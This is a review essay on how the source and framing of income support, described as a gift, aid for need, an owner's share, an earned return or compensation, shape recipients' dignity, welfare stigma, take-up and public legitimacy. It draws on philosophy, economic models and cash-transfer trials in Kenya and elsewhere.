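# How the source and framing of income support affect recipients' dignity and the payment's legitimacy

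## Source, framing, dignity and legitimacy: what the terms mean

Income support is money that people receive outside wages and private contracts, as a regular benefit or a single payment, from a state, a charity, a company or a fund. Most research on it covers how much people get, what they spend it on and whether they work less. A smaller literature in sociology, psychology, anthropology and political science covers whether the source of the money and the payer's stated reason for it also matter. The same sum might make a recipient feel respected or like a beggar, and taxpayers might accept or resent it depending on what it is called. The question became more pressing in 2026, when several governments, politicians and companies proposed payments out of the wealth that artificial intelligence creates.

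### One payment, five descriptions

Someone who gives a person $1,000 could explain the payment in at least five ways, each creating a different relationship between payer and recipient.

| Description | The payer's explanation | Position of the recipient | Position of the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | "We wanted to help you." | Someone lucky, who owes thanks and might have got nothing | A generous giver, free to stop |
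| Help for need | "You qualify because your income is low." | A person in difficulty, who may have to prove it | A provider with a duty to the poor and a reason to check who is poor |
| Owner's share | "This is your part of what we all own." | A co-owner, with the same claim as the other owners | A manager handing over what already belongs to the recipient |
| Earned return | "This is for your work, your taxes or your data." | A contributor who gave something first | A debtor settling up |
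| Compensation | "This makes good a loss." | An injured party | Whoever caused the loss or answers for it |

In *How do we know whether a monetary transaction is a gift* (1998), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer sorted all payments into gifts, entitlements and compensation. For Zelizer, a gift implies closeness or inequality between the parties and some arbitrariness. An entitlement is a right to a share, and implies that the recipient has a strong claim to power and autonomy. Compensation is a direct exchange, with bargaining and some distance between the parties, so Zelizer's use of the word is closer to the table's earned return than to payment for a harm.

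Help for need has no fixed place in that scheme. A benefit may be a legal entitlement and still feel like a gift to the person claiming it. Ruth Patrick and Mark Simpson, in *Conceptualising dignity in the context of social security*, quote Isobella, a disability claimant in Leeds, who believed in the entitlement but still felt, when claiming, as if she were saying "oh, please give me something".

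Compensation need not involve an admission of fault. Uganda, for example, lets refugees work and move freely, and gives Ugandans 30% of the foreign aid meant for refugees. In *Can Redistribution Change Policy Views?*, Baseler, Ginn and colleagues (2024) gave cash grants to randomly chosen Ugandans and told them that the money was aid shared from the refugee response. The grants substantially changed recipients' policy preferences for at least two years.

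Payers do not control how recipients describe a payment. The US charity GiveDirectly makes unconditional cash transfers, which come with no requirements about work or spending. In *The gift of free money*, the anthropologist Mario Schmidt (2022) studied its $1,000 transfer around a market town in western Kenya, where almost half of the households refused it. Some chiefs and recipients treated the money as the start of a lasting gift relationship. Politicians and church leaders saw it as an attack on their say over who gets what. Many residents thought the cash was given in exchange for their children's blood. One man refused because his father and his church had taught him to take nothing for free. Mary Akoth, whom the US broadcaster PBS interviewed in western Kenya, similarly objected to money one has not worked for, saying "you cannot be comfortable taking it". Schmidt argues that GiveDirectly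 presented the money as free of any relationship, and that people who could not believe in such money supplied a relationship themselves.

### Source, framing and design

The source of a payment is who pays and where the money comes from, for example taxes, donations, oil revenue or company shares. Its framing is what the payer tells recipients and the public about what the money is and why recipients are getting it. Its design is the rules and procedure: who qualifies, whether they must apply, how much arrives and how often, and who can see them receiving it. A means test, which limits a payment to people below a set income or wealth, is part of the design. It also constrains the framing, because officials can hardly call a payment an owner's share while asking for proof of poverty.

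There is some evidence that source matters even when the help itself is much the same. For *COVID-19's ambiguous parcel*, Ekeland (2021) did about a year of fieldwork in a small South African town where people feared the humiliation of owing money to neighbours or relatives, and several dreaded it more than going hungry. That worry never came up when they talked about food parcels from the state's social security agency. Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) tested programme design in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* by showing 4,000 Americans pairs of invented benefit programmes and asking which carried more stigma. Respondents picked programmes for families of three on $10,000 or less more often than programmes with a limit of $58,000, by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points depending on the question.

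Real schemes seldom change one thing at a time. A 2018 law of the Scottish Parliament changed the framing of social security. It opens with *The Scottish social security principles*, which describe social security as a human right and an investment in the people of Scotland, and put respect for dignity at the heart of the system. The payer also changed, from a UK department to a new Scottish agency, and so did the design. Patrick and Simpson point to the end of private-sector assessments for disability benefits and of compulsion in the devolved employment schemes. If Scottish claimants now feel better treated than English ones, we cannot tell from that difference alone how much the wording contributed.

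In the South African town, the state's parcels failed to arrive, so a committee of community leaders, farmers and business owners delivered its own to 132 households. The committee was neither the state nor quite a neighbour, so nobody knew what accepting its food would mean. Its leaders, wary of rumours of corruption, made recipients sign for the parcels and pose for photographs, including a woman who protested that she was in her nightgown. Some residents began to describe the food as a rightful share of the community's wealth, which would leave them owing nothing to anyone in particular. Another resident, Janine, called a parcel from a separate local distribution humiliating. Her reasons concerned amount, source and eligibility: it would barely last a week, she did not know on whose behalf it came, and her next-door neighbour had got none.

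A comparison between places can mislead even when the scheme seems to be the same. According to GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016), over 95% of eligible people accepted its transfers in Siaya county, while about 45% of households declined in and around Homa Bay. The charity and the kind of payment were the same, which suggests that local beliefs explain the difference, but the method of choosing households had also changed. Schmidt reports that GiveDirectly at first chose households by their thatched roofs, and that in Homa Bay, where few such roofs remained, it tried a series of other criteria that confused people.

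An experiment that changes only the words avoids much of this, but not all of it, because words carry information. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, observe that people who learn one fact about an imagined case revise their beliefs about the rest. For example, respondents who read that a country is a democracy also change their view of where it is. Someone who reads the word "dividend" may likewise assume that everybody gets the money, nobody has to apply and it will come again next year. If "dividend" then wins more approval than "welfare", respondents may be approving of the design they imagined.

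### Dignity

*The Dignity Report* (2022), by the global development research organisation IDinsight, takes the view that all people have an equal, unearned worth, which entitles them to "recognition respect", the respect due to someone simply for being a person. Bad treatment fails to respect that worth but does not lower it, so no payment can change a person's dignity in this sense. A payment can, however, change the experience of dignity, both inner (whether recipients can respect themselves while receiving the money) and outer (whether others treat them as equals).

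These can occur separately. Isobella's difficulty began with an upbringing in which "you paid your own way", before any official had spoken to her. Sophie, a single parent in the same Leeds interviews, had applied for 23 jobs and told her adviser so, but felt from the adviser's look that staff saw her as one of the "low-lifes". Better manners might have helped Sophie more than Isobella, though small courtesies may not be enough. IDinsight's *A dignity framework for respectful development* describes an experiment in which low-effort acts of respect by a charity did not improve the wellbeing or self-efficacy of low-income Kenyans.

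The size of a payment affects recipients' dignity however the payment is described. Patrick and Simpson's account of dignity includes enough money for a minimum standard of living, as well as respectful treatment and self-worth. Cath, one of the Leeds claimants, ate mouldy bread in the days before her benefit arrived and spoke of "a feeling of worthlessness as a human being". In *Social assistance and dignity*, Wright, Neves and colleagues found that using the money from South Africa's Child Support Grant protected women's dignity in some respects, but the small amount and the application process worked against it. A fair test of two ways of describing a payment therefore has to keep the amount the same.

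Dignity also means different things in different places. IDinsight notes that Syrian refugees use the word *karama* for rights, respect and independence through self-reliance. For people who think of dignity that way, an owner's share could support it less fully than an earned return would.

### Stigma and take-up

Stigma is the lowered standing that comes with receiving a payment. It can take the form of beliefs that others hold about recipients, for instance that they are poor through their own choices. Recipients may also expect others to look down on them, whether or not they do, or feel ashamed of themselves. Lasky-Fink and colleagues built a survey scale that makes similar distinctions and separately measures whether people expect to be treated badly while claiming.

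Researchers use these terms differently. Baumberg Geiger (2015), in *The stigma of claiming benefits*, uses "personal stigma" for a person's own view that claiming is shameful, and measures it by asking whether people *should* feel ashamed. A yes from someone who has never claimed is stigma held by others. A yes from a claimant comes close to stigma turned on oneself, though claimants often see their own claim as deserved and other people's as scrounging. Different forms of stigma also respond to different remedies. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which researchers reduced eligible people's worry about public stigma but found no change in their behaviour, possibly because of private shame or the work of applying.

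Two studies published by the British charity Turn2us differ on whether stigma comes from the idea of the payment or from the way officials run it. *Benefits Stigma in Britain*, based partly on a 2012 survey, argued that benefits carry stigma mainly when people see them as an undeserved gift that the recipient does not return. The more recent *Stigma in the System* found that claimants experienced stigma primarily through the design and delivery of benefits, and 64% felt that officials were trying to catch them out. The findings are compatible, since officials who see benefits as an undeserved gift have a reason to suspect claimants. But they suggest that renaming a benefit may achieve little if the application process stays the same.

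Take-up is the share of eligible people who claim a payment. Lasky-Fink and colleagues report that up to half of those eligible for US benefit programmes do not take part, and means-tested systems generally have lower take-up than others. But low take-up is only weak evidence of stigma, because ignorance and paperwork also stop people claiming. Baumberg Geiger's review of earlier surveys found that only 5 to 25% of eligible non-claimants cite shame. Most say that they do not need the money or do not qualify. Stigma may deter fewer people than campaigners suppose, or people may be embarrassed to admit to it, and we cannot tell which from the surveys.

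### Legitimacy

A payment has legitimacy when people accept that both the payment and whoever pays it are rightful. Welfare state researchers usually mean acceptance by voters. *The social legitimacy of differently targeted benefits* (Van Oorschot and Roosma, 2015) defines social legitimacy as the degree to which the general public supports a benefit, and argues that it only makes sense as a comparison between the support for one benefit and another in a given place and period. Recipients also have a view of a payment's legitimacy, which shows in whether they accept the money and on what understanding.

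A payment can seem legitimate to the people who fund it but not to those offered it, or the reverse. GiveDirectly's donors were willing to give $1,000 to each poor household, and one foundation alone had given $25 million, but nearly half of the households in Homa Bay refused the money. The charity attributed the refusals to disbelief that a newcomer would hand over roughly a year's salary, and to rumours of cults and devil worship. After it sent out local organisers and went on the radio, refusals in parts of one subcounty fell from 80% to 20% within two months, but in another they stayed at about 40%. In Britain the doubt lies more with the people who pay. Isobella regarded disability benefit as a right, whereas one Scottish politician interviewed by Simpson thought it unfair that low-paid workers should pay taxes so that claimants could receive more than the workers do. Most of the interviewees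 who discussed fairness disagreed with the politician.

Dignity and legitimacy can also conflict. The American commentator Charles Murray has argued that "stigma makes generosity feasible" because if claiming is unpleasant, only those in real need will do it, and taxpayers will tolerate paying them well. Similarly, the photographs in the South African town protected the organisers against accusations of theft but harmed the recipients' dignity.

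### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of gifts, ownership and desert explain why the way a payment is described might matter, and in which direction. They do not predict how large any effect would be, and rival theories can predict opposite effects.

Cash trials, which give money to people at random and compare them with others, are good at showing how money affects wellbeing or trust. But if every recipient hears the same explanation of the payment, the trial cannot show how that explanation affected them. In *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (2019), Jeremy Shapiro randomly gave low-income Kenyans either a farming programme, which included poultry and farm advice, or its cost in cash, and measured outcomes including their feelings of autonomy. The study did not test whether the way the cash is described matters.

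Experiments that change only the words come closest to isolating framing, within the limit that Dafoe and colleagues identified, but they may capture a first reaction that later fades. Source can be studied in a similar way. In *Soft Power Through (Humanitarian) Aid*, Fajardo-Steinhäuser (2025) independently randomised which of 2,450 vulnerable women in Pakistan received four monthly payments of $25 and which received information about the aid's foreign source. This separates the effect of the money from the effect of knowing where it came from, though the women may still have drawn their own conclusions about the donor's motives.

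Surveys reach whole populations and can compare many benefits at once, but shame distorts the answers. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2025), in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, found that people are less likely to hide their benefits from interviewers where more of those around them also receive benefits. Official records avoid this problem and show who claimed, but not why others didn't. Interviews and fieldwork supply reasons, but from very few people. Schmidt's article and the Leeds study each rest on about fifteen people. Such studies can establish that some recipients see a payment in a certain way, but not how many do.

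Resource dividends such as Alaska's, which pays residents from the state's oil wealth, are real payments made on a large scale over many years. But each has one source, one name and one set of rules, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the public's attachment to it. Polls record what people say they would accept, and respondents give up nothing by saying it. In an online experiment by IDinsight, members of the public offered 60% more in hypothetical donations to charities that promised to emphasise dignity. However, *A dignity framework for respectful development*, also by IDinsight, reports that individual donors would not cover the cost of such efforts.

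## Why a share might be received differently from a gift: the theories

### The debt that a gift leaves

The case for a share over a gift usually starts from an older claim that gifts put the receiver in debt. The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in *The Gift* (1925) that presents which look voluntary come with obligations. A summary by the reference publisher EBSCO lists three obligations, which are to give, to accept and to repay. In Mauss's Polynesian examples, part of the giver stays in the object, so anyone who keeps it and returns nothing keeps part of another person.

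Someone who cannot repay fails in the last of these obligations. Mauss thought that in modern Europe an unreturned gift still lowers the person who accepted it, especially if they never meant to return anything. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who had worked for a charitable foundation, wrote in a foreword to the book that people praise charity as a Christian virtue but "we know that it wounds".

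A poor household that receives $1,000 from a foreign donor cannot repay it. It can offer thanks and deference, but both place the household below the donor. The rumours in Homa Bay that GiveDirectly wanted children's blood in exchange for its cash fit this account, with the blood as the repayment.

Recipients can avoid the debt that a gift creates in two ways. The payer can let them do something in return, so that the money is earned, or they can already have a right to the money, so that it isn't a gift. Nothing in Mauss's argument favors one over the other. Defenders of a share choose the second, and many of their critics prefer the first.

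### Paine's ground-rent

The pamphleteer Thomas Paine made the classic case for a payment by right in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), writing that "it is a right, and not a charity, that I am pleading for." He argued that uncultivated land was the common property of the human race because nobody made the earth. Cultivation raised the land's value about tenfold, by his estimate, and whoever did the cultivating owns that improvement. But nobody can separate the improvement from the soil, so private owners ended up with both, and more than half the inhabitants of every nation lost their inheritance without compensation. Paine concluded that every landowner owes the community a ground-rent.

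Paine proposed paying everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. A levy on estates at death would fund the payments, at 10% or more if the property passed to distant relatives or strangers. He estimated that about a thirtieth of England's national capital of £1,300 million changed hands through deaths each year, so the levy would raise nearly £5.7 million. That would cover 400,000 older people and 90,000 young adults, with a little left for disabled people under 50.

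Not all of Paine's reasons treat the payment as an owner's share. The £15 is also "compensation in part" for the lost inheritance, although Paine blames the system and not any living landowner. Common ownership of the soil cannot justify taxing money and goods, so Paine defends that tax by arguing that nobody could grow rich alone on an island and that the rich owe part of their fortunes back to society, out of justice and gratitude. Here the rich should be grateful, whereas in charity the poor are supposed to be grateful to them. Paine adds that many fortunes come from paying workers too little, which makes the payment look like overdue wages. A modern fund that draws on company profits would have to rely more on these arguments about society and wages than on the one about land.

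Paine wanted the fund to pay "rich or poor" alike, to prevent "invidious distinctions", but he also proposed that each district keep an "honorary register" of people who put off collecting until the fund had grown. Publicly honouring people who left their money in the fund would make those who collected it look needy, which would bring back the distinction he wanted to prevent.

Paine also expected the payments to make wealth more acceptable. He thought that once people saw the national fund grow whenever private fortunes did, their hostility to the rich would fade and property would be safer. This claim about the legitimacy of the payer is independent of the claim about the dignity of the recipient.

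### Ferguson's rightful share

The anthropologist James Ferguson developed a similar idea in *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), a book about cash grants in southern Africa, where many people have little prospect of a steady job. In *"Give a Man a Fish" Author Discusses Wealth Distribution And Poverty* (2018), an interview with the Oklahoma public radio station KGOU, he suggested thinking of money for the poor as a share of national wealth, which can mean minerals or technology.

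Ferguson's central point is that withholding someone's share wrongs them, whereas deciding not to give a gift does not. A person who receives a share therefore owes no thanks and can complain if it is late. A share also differs from a sale because the recipient only has to belong to the group, without giving anything in return. Replacing "assistance" with a share would include many more people, since a co-owner does not have to be poor, old or sick to qualify. Alaska's oil dividend is the best-known payment based on something like this principle.

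Sharing does not necessarily make people equals. A review published by the Basic Income Earth Network notes that Ferguson's book treats dependence as part of sharing, and that the arrangement does not fit neatly under either equality or inequality. Children get their share of dinner without owing anything for it, but their parents still decide what to cook. If dignity includes being treated as an equal, a share could relieve people of shame without giving them full dignity.

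Critics of Ferguson object that his book describes how people distribute money without examining the power relations that left them dependent on it. Those power relations may also affect whether recipients believe that a grant is a share. Owners can usually demand accounts, vote on how to run the property or sell their part of it. If a government calls a grant a share of the country's mines but gives recipients no say over the mines and can cut the grant whenever it likes, recipients might reasonably see it as a gift.

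### Having to prove need

The British philosopher Jonathan Wolff thought that claimants are hurt by the questions officials ask. His *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998) criticises luck egalitarianism, the theory that justice means compensating people for bad luck they did not bring on themselves. To apply it, a state has to distinguish people who lack talent from people who will not try. Claimants who have failed to find work while everybody around them finds it easily must admit this to themselves and then convince an official of it. Wolff called this "shameful revelation". It would hurt just as much if the money came from a fund the claimant partly owned.

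The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected to the reason behind the payment as well as to the questioning. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she imagined compensation cheques arriving with an explanatory letter from a "State Equality Board". In the letter to people without marketable talents, the Board regrets that others do not value what little they have to offer, and promises that "we'll let you share in the bounty of what we have produced". The letter uses the word "share", yet no self-respecting person could read it without feeling insulted. Calling a payment a share does not make it an owner's share if the rest of the message is that the recipient is inferior.

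Anderson argued that leaving the letters unsent would not help much, because people would still know why they were getting the money. She distinguished compassion, which responds to the fact that someone is badly off, from pity, which responds to the fact that they are worse off than oneself. "Pity is incompatible with respecting the dignity of others," she wrote. She thought people who need extra help, such as a wheelchair to get about, should be able to claim it as equal citizens, because a democratic state owes everyone the means to take part in society.

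The two objections have different remedies. A government that found poor people through its tax records and paid them without an application would spare them the shameful revelation Wolff describes. It might still fail Anderson's standard if it told the public that the money made up for recipients' deficiencies.

*What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* defends luck egalitarianism against Wolff by arguing that people feel ashamed only when they think they lack something a person needs in order to have value. In an ideal egalitarian society, nobody would think that about earning power, so a claimant could admit to having little of it as easily as to being short. This may be right about an ideal society, but it is less helpful where people do rank one another by what they earn. It also suggests that proving need should be more humiliating where people attach more importance to paid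 work.

### Self-respect from contributing

All these arguments assume that the harm to recipients comes from something payers do and would end if they stopped. On another view, people respect themselves because they contribute, and no way of handing out money can replace that. Mary Akoth, who lives in western Kenya and was uncomfortable with money she had not worked for, is an everyday example.

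Anderson holds a form of this view. She thinks one thing a person needs to take part in the economy as an equal is for others to recognise their productive contributions. In her view, most people who can work and can find a job should get their income that way, and citizens do not owe one another the freedom to be "beach bums". But she counts many activities as contributions. Michael Jordan could not have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court, and parents who stay at home are raising the next generation of workers. Payments on these grounds would be an earned return, and far more people would qualify for them than have a wage.

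The philosopher Angelika Krebs makes a similar complaint about basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In *Why Mothers Should Be Fed* (2000), she accuses its best-known defender, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, of selling out the right to work and the right to have one's work recognised, including work in the family. A mother looking after three children would get the same payment as a man who does nothing all day. She would be better off, but her work would still not be recognised. Krebs still thinks a case for basic income is possible on other grounds.

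If they are right, a share could remove the sense of obligation that a gift creates without restoring self-respect. A laid-off worker might accept a dividend without embarrassment and still feel useless.

### Should surfers be fed?

Contribution also matters to the people who pay. The political theorist Stuart White argues that an unconditional income breaks the principle of reciprocity, under which people who benefit from others' work should do something productive in return if they can. On this view, people who surf all day off Malibu, an example used by the American philosopher John Rawls, have no claim to public support. According to *Why surfers should not matter* (2023), the lack of a work requirement is still the most contested part of the theory of basic income.

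*Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (Van Parijs, 1991), a reply to Rawls, argues that a just society gives everyone the means to pursue their own idea of a good life, whether that is surfing or working. To show that this does not rob the workers, Van Parijs imagines two people with equal plots of land. Crazy wants to work as much as possible and Lazy does not, so Lazy rents him her plot and lives modestly on the income. Crazy has no complaint, because he is paying to use land that was never his, and he keeps whatever he grows beyond the rent.

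In this argument, a basic income is rent paid to everyone for the use of things that nobody now alive made. Van Parijs extends the argument from land to jobs. When good jobs are scarce, whoever has one holds an asset that others want, and a tax on wages can recover part of its value for them. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, calls such assets "gift-like resources" and explains that some liberals reject work conditions on them because these conditions favour one way of life over another. On this view, the surfer's basic income is not a gift from the worker, because the worker is using part of the surfer's share of what nature and earlier generations gave them both.

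How far this answers White depends on how much of a country's income comes from such assets. If only a small part does, they justify only a small basic income, and anything above it has to come from other people's work. The step from land to jobs is also disputed. David Piachaud, a professor of social policy, objects that Van Parijs overlooks the difference between people who cannot find work and people who prefer leisure. An article published by BIEN rejects the objection. The distinction makes no difference in the story of the two plots, since Lazy did not want to farm and still collects rent, but it is harder to believe that someone who never wanted a job loses anything when another person takes it.

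*Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* (2024) points out instead that people who earn more under such schemes always end up with more. Suppose everyone gets $10,000 and pays 40% tax on whatever they earn. Someone who earns nothing has $10,000, someone who earns $20,000 has $22,000 and someone who earns $50,000 has $40,000. Anyone earning above $25,000 pays in more than they get out. Workers still gain from working, though White could reply that the surfer still gives nothing back.

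Birnbaum finds a tension in Van Parijs's position. Van Parijs wants the public to hold a strong work ethic, because more work at a given tax rate means more money for the basic income. Birnbaum argues that such an ethic would cancel much of the freedom the payment was meant to bring. It could also harm recipients' dignity, since a country might pay people who surf instead of working as co-owners while bringing everyone up to despise them.

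### Who seems deserving

Most voters judge income support by whether recipients deserve help, not by theories of property. In 2000 the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed five criteria that people use to make this judgement, which researchers call the CARIN criteria. People favour recipients who are not to blame for their situation (control), are grateful and compliant (attitude), have contributed or are trying to (reciprocity), resemble them (identity), and really are in need (need).

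The attitude criterion complicates the case for replacing gifts with shares. Gratitude makes recipients look more deserving, but according to Mauss and Ferguson it is part of what lowers them. People who follow Paine and say they are claiming a right, not charity, may gain self-respect but lose public sympathy.

If the public accepts that recipients are owners, it may not apply the criteria, because people don't ask whether a shareholder is needy or has looked for work. But if people hear the word "dividend" and think of welfare, a payment to everyone should do badly on need and contribution, because it also goes to the rich and the idle. It does better on identity, at least when it goes only to fellow citizens, although people may then disagree about which newcomers count as owners.

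### Stigma as a cost of claiming

Economists treat all of this more simply. The American economist Robert Moffitt proposed a model in 1983 to explain why many people who qualify for welfare do not take it. In the model, people value money but also lose something by being on welfare, because it costs them self-respect. The loss is a fixed cost, which does not depend on the size of the benefit. If *y* is a person's income, *b* the benefit, *u* the satisfaction they get from money and *φ* the cost of stigma, they claim when

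*u(y + b) − φ > u(y)*

As an illustration, suppose a person with an income of $10,000 qualifies for a $1,000 benefit, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The benefit would raise their satisfaction by ln(11,000) − ln(10,000) = ln(1.1), or about 0.095. They would claim it if stigma lowered their satisfaction by 0.05, but not if stigma lowered it by 0.12. In the second case, they would claim only once the benefit reached about $1,275.

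Stigma also hurts the person who claims. With a stigma cost of 0.05, the $1,000 is worth only as much to them as about $464 without stigma. This person would still count as a success in take-up figures. Someone with the same stigma cost and an income of $20,000 would not claim, because the $1,000 is worth only 0.049 to them.

Moffitt's model does not explain where *φ* comes from, and the philosophers and anthropologists can be read as offering rival explanations of it. If a new description of the payment cut the second person's cost from 0.12 to 0.08, that person would claim it. Researchers usually estimate stigma by counting the eligible people who don't claim and attributing to stigma whatever the model's other factors don't explain. That remainder can include the effects of ignorance and paperwork.

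### Resentment and inference

In *Understanding Welfare Stigma* (1992), the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate proposed two models to explain the stigma of welfare. In the first, taxpayers resent paying for people who they think could support themselves, and claimants feel that resentment. The second, which they call statistical discrimination, does not require resentment. People cannot see one another's character directly, so they treat being on welfare as a clue to it.

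Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are work-shy, and 200 people claim a benefit, including 60 of the work-shy. A neighbour who knows only that you live there would put the chance that you are work-shy at 10%. They should raise it to 30% if they learn that you claim, or lower it to 5% if they learn that you do not. The inference is statistically sound but unfair to the 140 claimants who are not work-shy. If 60 of those 140 stop claiming out of embarrassment, the work-shy make up 43% of the remaining claimants, so claiming looks worse.

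Charles Murray and some economists have suggested using stigma to keep out people who do not need the money. That only works if those people mind the stigma more than people who do need the money. In this town, the people who needed the money minded the stigma more.

An automatic payment to everybody should remove the inference. If all 1,000 adults receive the money and 10% of them are work-shy, the neighbour learns nothing from your receiving it. The payment has to be both automatic and universal. If it is automatic but goes only to the poor, receiving it still shows that you are poor. If it is open to all but people have to apply, applying is again a clue to character, and Paine's honorary register would have made not applying a public virtue.

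Resentment is harder to get rid of. A payment to everyone costs more, and people who pay in more than they get out may resent those who do not work, even though all of them receive the same cheque. Funding the payment from a source such as oil or land, rather than from taxes on wages, should help because then no worker has visibly paid for an idle neighbour. That is a reason to expect the source to matter to the public even if recipients do not care about it.

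### Predictions that separate the theories

Because the theories place the injury differently, they predict different results when a payer changes one thing and keeps the amount the same.

| What the payer changes | If the injury is an unpaid debt | If the injury is having to prove need | If the injury is not contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the payment a share instead of a gift | Less shame | No change | Little change |
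| Pays poor people from tax records, with no application | No change | Less shame | No change |
| Lets recipients do useful work in exchange | Less shame, because they have made a return | Less shame only if the work replaces the proof | More self-respect |
| Pays the same share to people with and without jobs | Equal comfort for both | Equal comfort for both | Less comfort for people without jobs |

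The last two rows matter most for the choice between a share and an earned return. If people without jobs are as comfortable with a dividend as people with jobs, and a chance to do something in exchange makes no difference, that would count against the contribution view. The opposite result would count against Ferguson's view that membership of the group alone should be enough.

Other tests could separate the two sources of stigma in Besley and Coate. Paying everyone instead of only the poor should end the inference about character, whatever the source of the money. Funding the payment from oil revenue instead of income tax should reduce resentment without changing the inference. Secrecy should help people who worry about what others think, but do little for those who are ashamed in private. *Stigma in Welfare Programs* found less stigma when claiming was harder for others to see, which fits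 a worry about reputation, though its method could not rule out private embarrassment.

If Mauss was right, recipients who have to say thank you should feel worse than those who do not, but if van Oorschot was right, the public should think them more deserving. An experiment would need to measure both how recipients feel and how the public judges them to detect both effects.

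## Cash trials that measured dignity, stigma or trust in government

To tell what a new description of a payment adds, researchers first need to know the effect of the money itself. Trials that gave every recipient the same explanation come closest to showing this. Most of them measured happiness or depression, and few measured whether recipients felt respected.

### Wellbeing as a stand-in for dignity

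*Psychology and Cash Transfers*, by Orkin and Ridley, summarizes meta-analyses of studies from low- and middle-income countries. Cash transfers raised happiness or life satisfaction by 0.13 to 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 56th percentile. Mental health improved by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the share of people with likely depression fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. These gains fade slowly and often last for years.

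Some of the gain in wellbeing may not come from the money. Larger transfers improved wellbeing more, but a line fitted through the results of many studies implied that even a tiny transfer would help a little. Orkin and Ridley suggest that recipients may believe someone selected them for a reason. If so, part of the measured effect of cash comes from how recipients explained the payment to themselves. Other possible explanations are that the first few dollars matter most, or that the studies differ in ways nobody recorded.

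One comparison in their review is relevant to the argument about contribution. Among refugees in Bangladesh with few chances to work, a paid job improved mental health four times as much as the same money without work. Anderson and Krebs would expect this, but a job also brings company and something to do all day, which might help even people who never felt ashamed of taking money.

Mental health is an imperfect guide to dignity. Someone who can now pay the rent may sleep better and still be ashamed of where the money came from. *Implications of Cash Transfer Programs for Mental Health Promotion among Families* (Lesser, Matalon and Clauss-Ehlers, 2024) reports mixed results on depression, anxiety, children's aggression and the stress hormone cortisol. Its closest evidence on self-respect comes from a New York pilot in which mothers received $100 or $20 a month and said the money had improved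 their self-esteem as mothers. IDinsight found few attempts to measure respect in development research, and those few used different questions even for similar encounters.

### Cash compared with farm programmes

*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, by Shapiro, reports a Kenyan trial that compared farming programmes with cash of equal cost. Shapiro asked about respect, using questions that Tom Wein's Dignity Project helped suggest. The trial covered 3,008 adults in Makueni county, and 2,887 of them answered the final survey. The programmes were farm training, a package of seed and fertiliser, or 25 vaccinated chicks. The cash, from about $15 to $120, arrived by mobile phone.

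Before anyone received anything, Shapiro asked each person how much cash would make them as well off as the programme would. About six months later, people who had received the option they valued more were no better off in consumption, food security, assets, psychological wellbeing or feelings of autonomy than those who had not, although economists would expect them to gain more. In an initial comparison they seemed to feel less autonomy, by 0.11 standard deviations, but 79% of them had received a programme, and the gap was no longer significant once Shapiro accounted for who had received cash.

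The test of preferences relies on valuations that may be inaccurate. The typical respondent valued the farm training at 10,000 shillings, though it cost about 1,500. People may have overestimated its benefits or found it hard to price. Shapiro thinks these errors would have to be severe to hide a benefit that mattered.

Cash recipients scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than programme recipients on an index of 14 questions about autonomy, dignity and trust (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). The two groups did not differ detectably in psychological wellbeing, so measuring only wellbeing would have missed the effect.

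The individual answers were less consistent than the index suggests. Wein, Lanthorn and Fischer (2022), in *Dignity in Practice*, name three ways of respecting people's dignity: representation (which includes feeling seen), agency (having real choices) and equality. In Shapiro's trial, the largest gains were in feeling seen. Cash recipients were more likely to say that the aid fitted their problems and that the charity had treated them as individuals, and less likely to say it had treated them with contempt.

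Cash recipients felt no more in control of their lives and no more like the charity's equals, although slightly fewer thought it had tried to push them into a decision. They also agreed no more strongly that other people and organisations enabled them to live with dignity, the only statement that used the word. Fewer felt able to ask the charity for what they needed (32%, against 38% of programme recipients), perhaps because the cash arrived by phone and the programmes came with staff. IDinsight concludes from this trial that cash is a more respectful kind of aid. That seems right about how people felt the charity treated them, but the evidence that cash changed how they saw themselves is much weaker.

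### Money compared with food

Cash does not always do better than in-kind aid. Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024), in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, ran five experiments with 3,110 people, one in Kenya and four online in the United States. In Kenya they recruited 500 people in Kibera, a low-income settlement in Nairobi, and offered half of them maize flour, sugar and cooking oil and the other half money to buy food. Each offer was worth 600 shillings, about two days' income, and people had to collect it in person.

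Almost everyone texted back to accept, but 87.6% collected the food and only 79.6% collected the money. When asked afterwards how the offer had made them feel about themselves, 141 of the 238 people in the food group used a word such as "loved", "respected" or "valued", compared with 120 of 243 in the money group. Only one person in the food group and six in the money group mentioned shame or embarrassment. The organisation that gave out the aid also asked the questions, so people may have been reluctant to complain.

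Participants in the American experiments imagined that the pandemic had left them at risk of going hungry and that a charity was offering help. Those offered food said they were more likely to accept than those offered money, by 0.4 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Drawing on a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, Kassirer and colleagues argue that people associate food with sharing among those who look after one another, and money with buying and selling. In their account, a sale requires giving something in return, so people who take money and have nothing to offer feel that they have broken a rule. This is close to Mauss's unpaid debt, except that here money creates the debt and food largely avoids it.

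The fifth experiment also varied who gave the help. Some of the 764 participants imagined that it came from the US government instead of a charity.

| Help offered | Likelihood of accepting (1–7) | Shame and similar feelings (1–7) | Feeling cared for, valued and so on (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from a charity | 6.16 | 3.40 | 4.99 |
| Money from a charity | 5.53 | 3.68 | 4.66 |
| Food from the government | 6.03 | 3.50 | 4.37 |
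| Money from the government | 6.17 | 2.94 | 4.16 |

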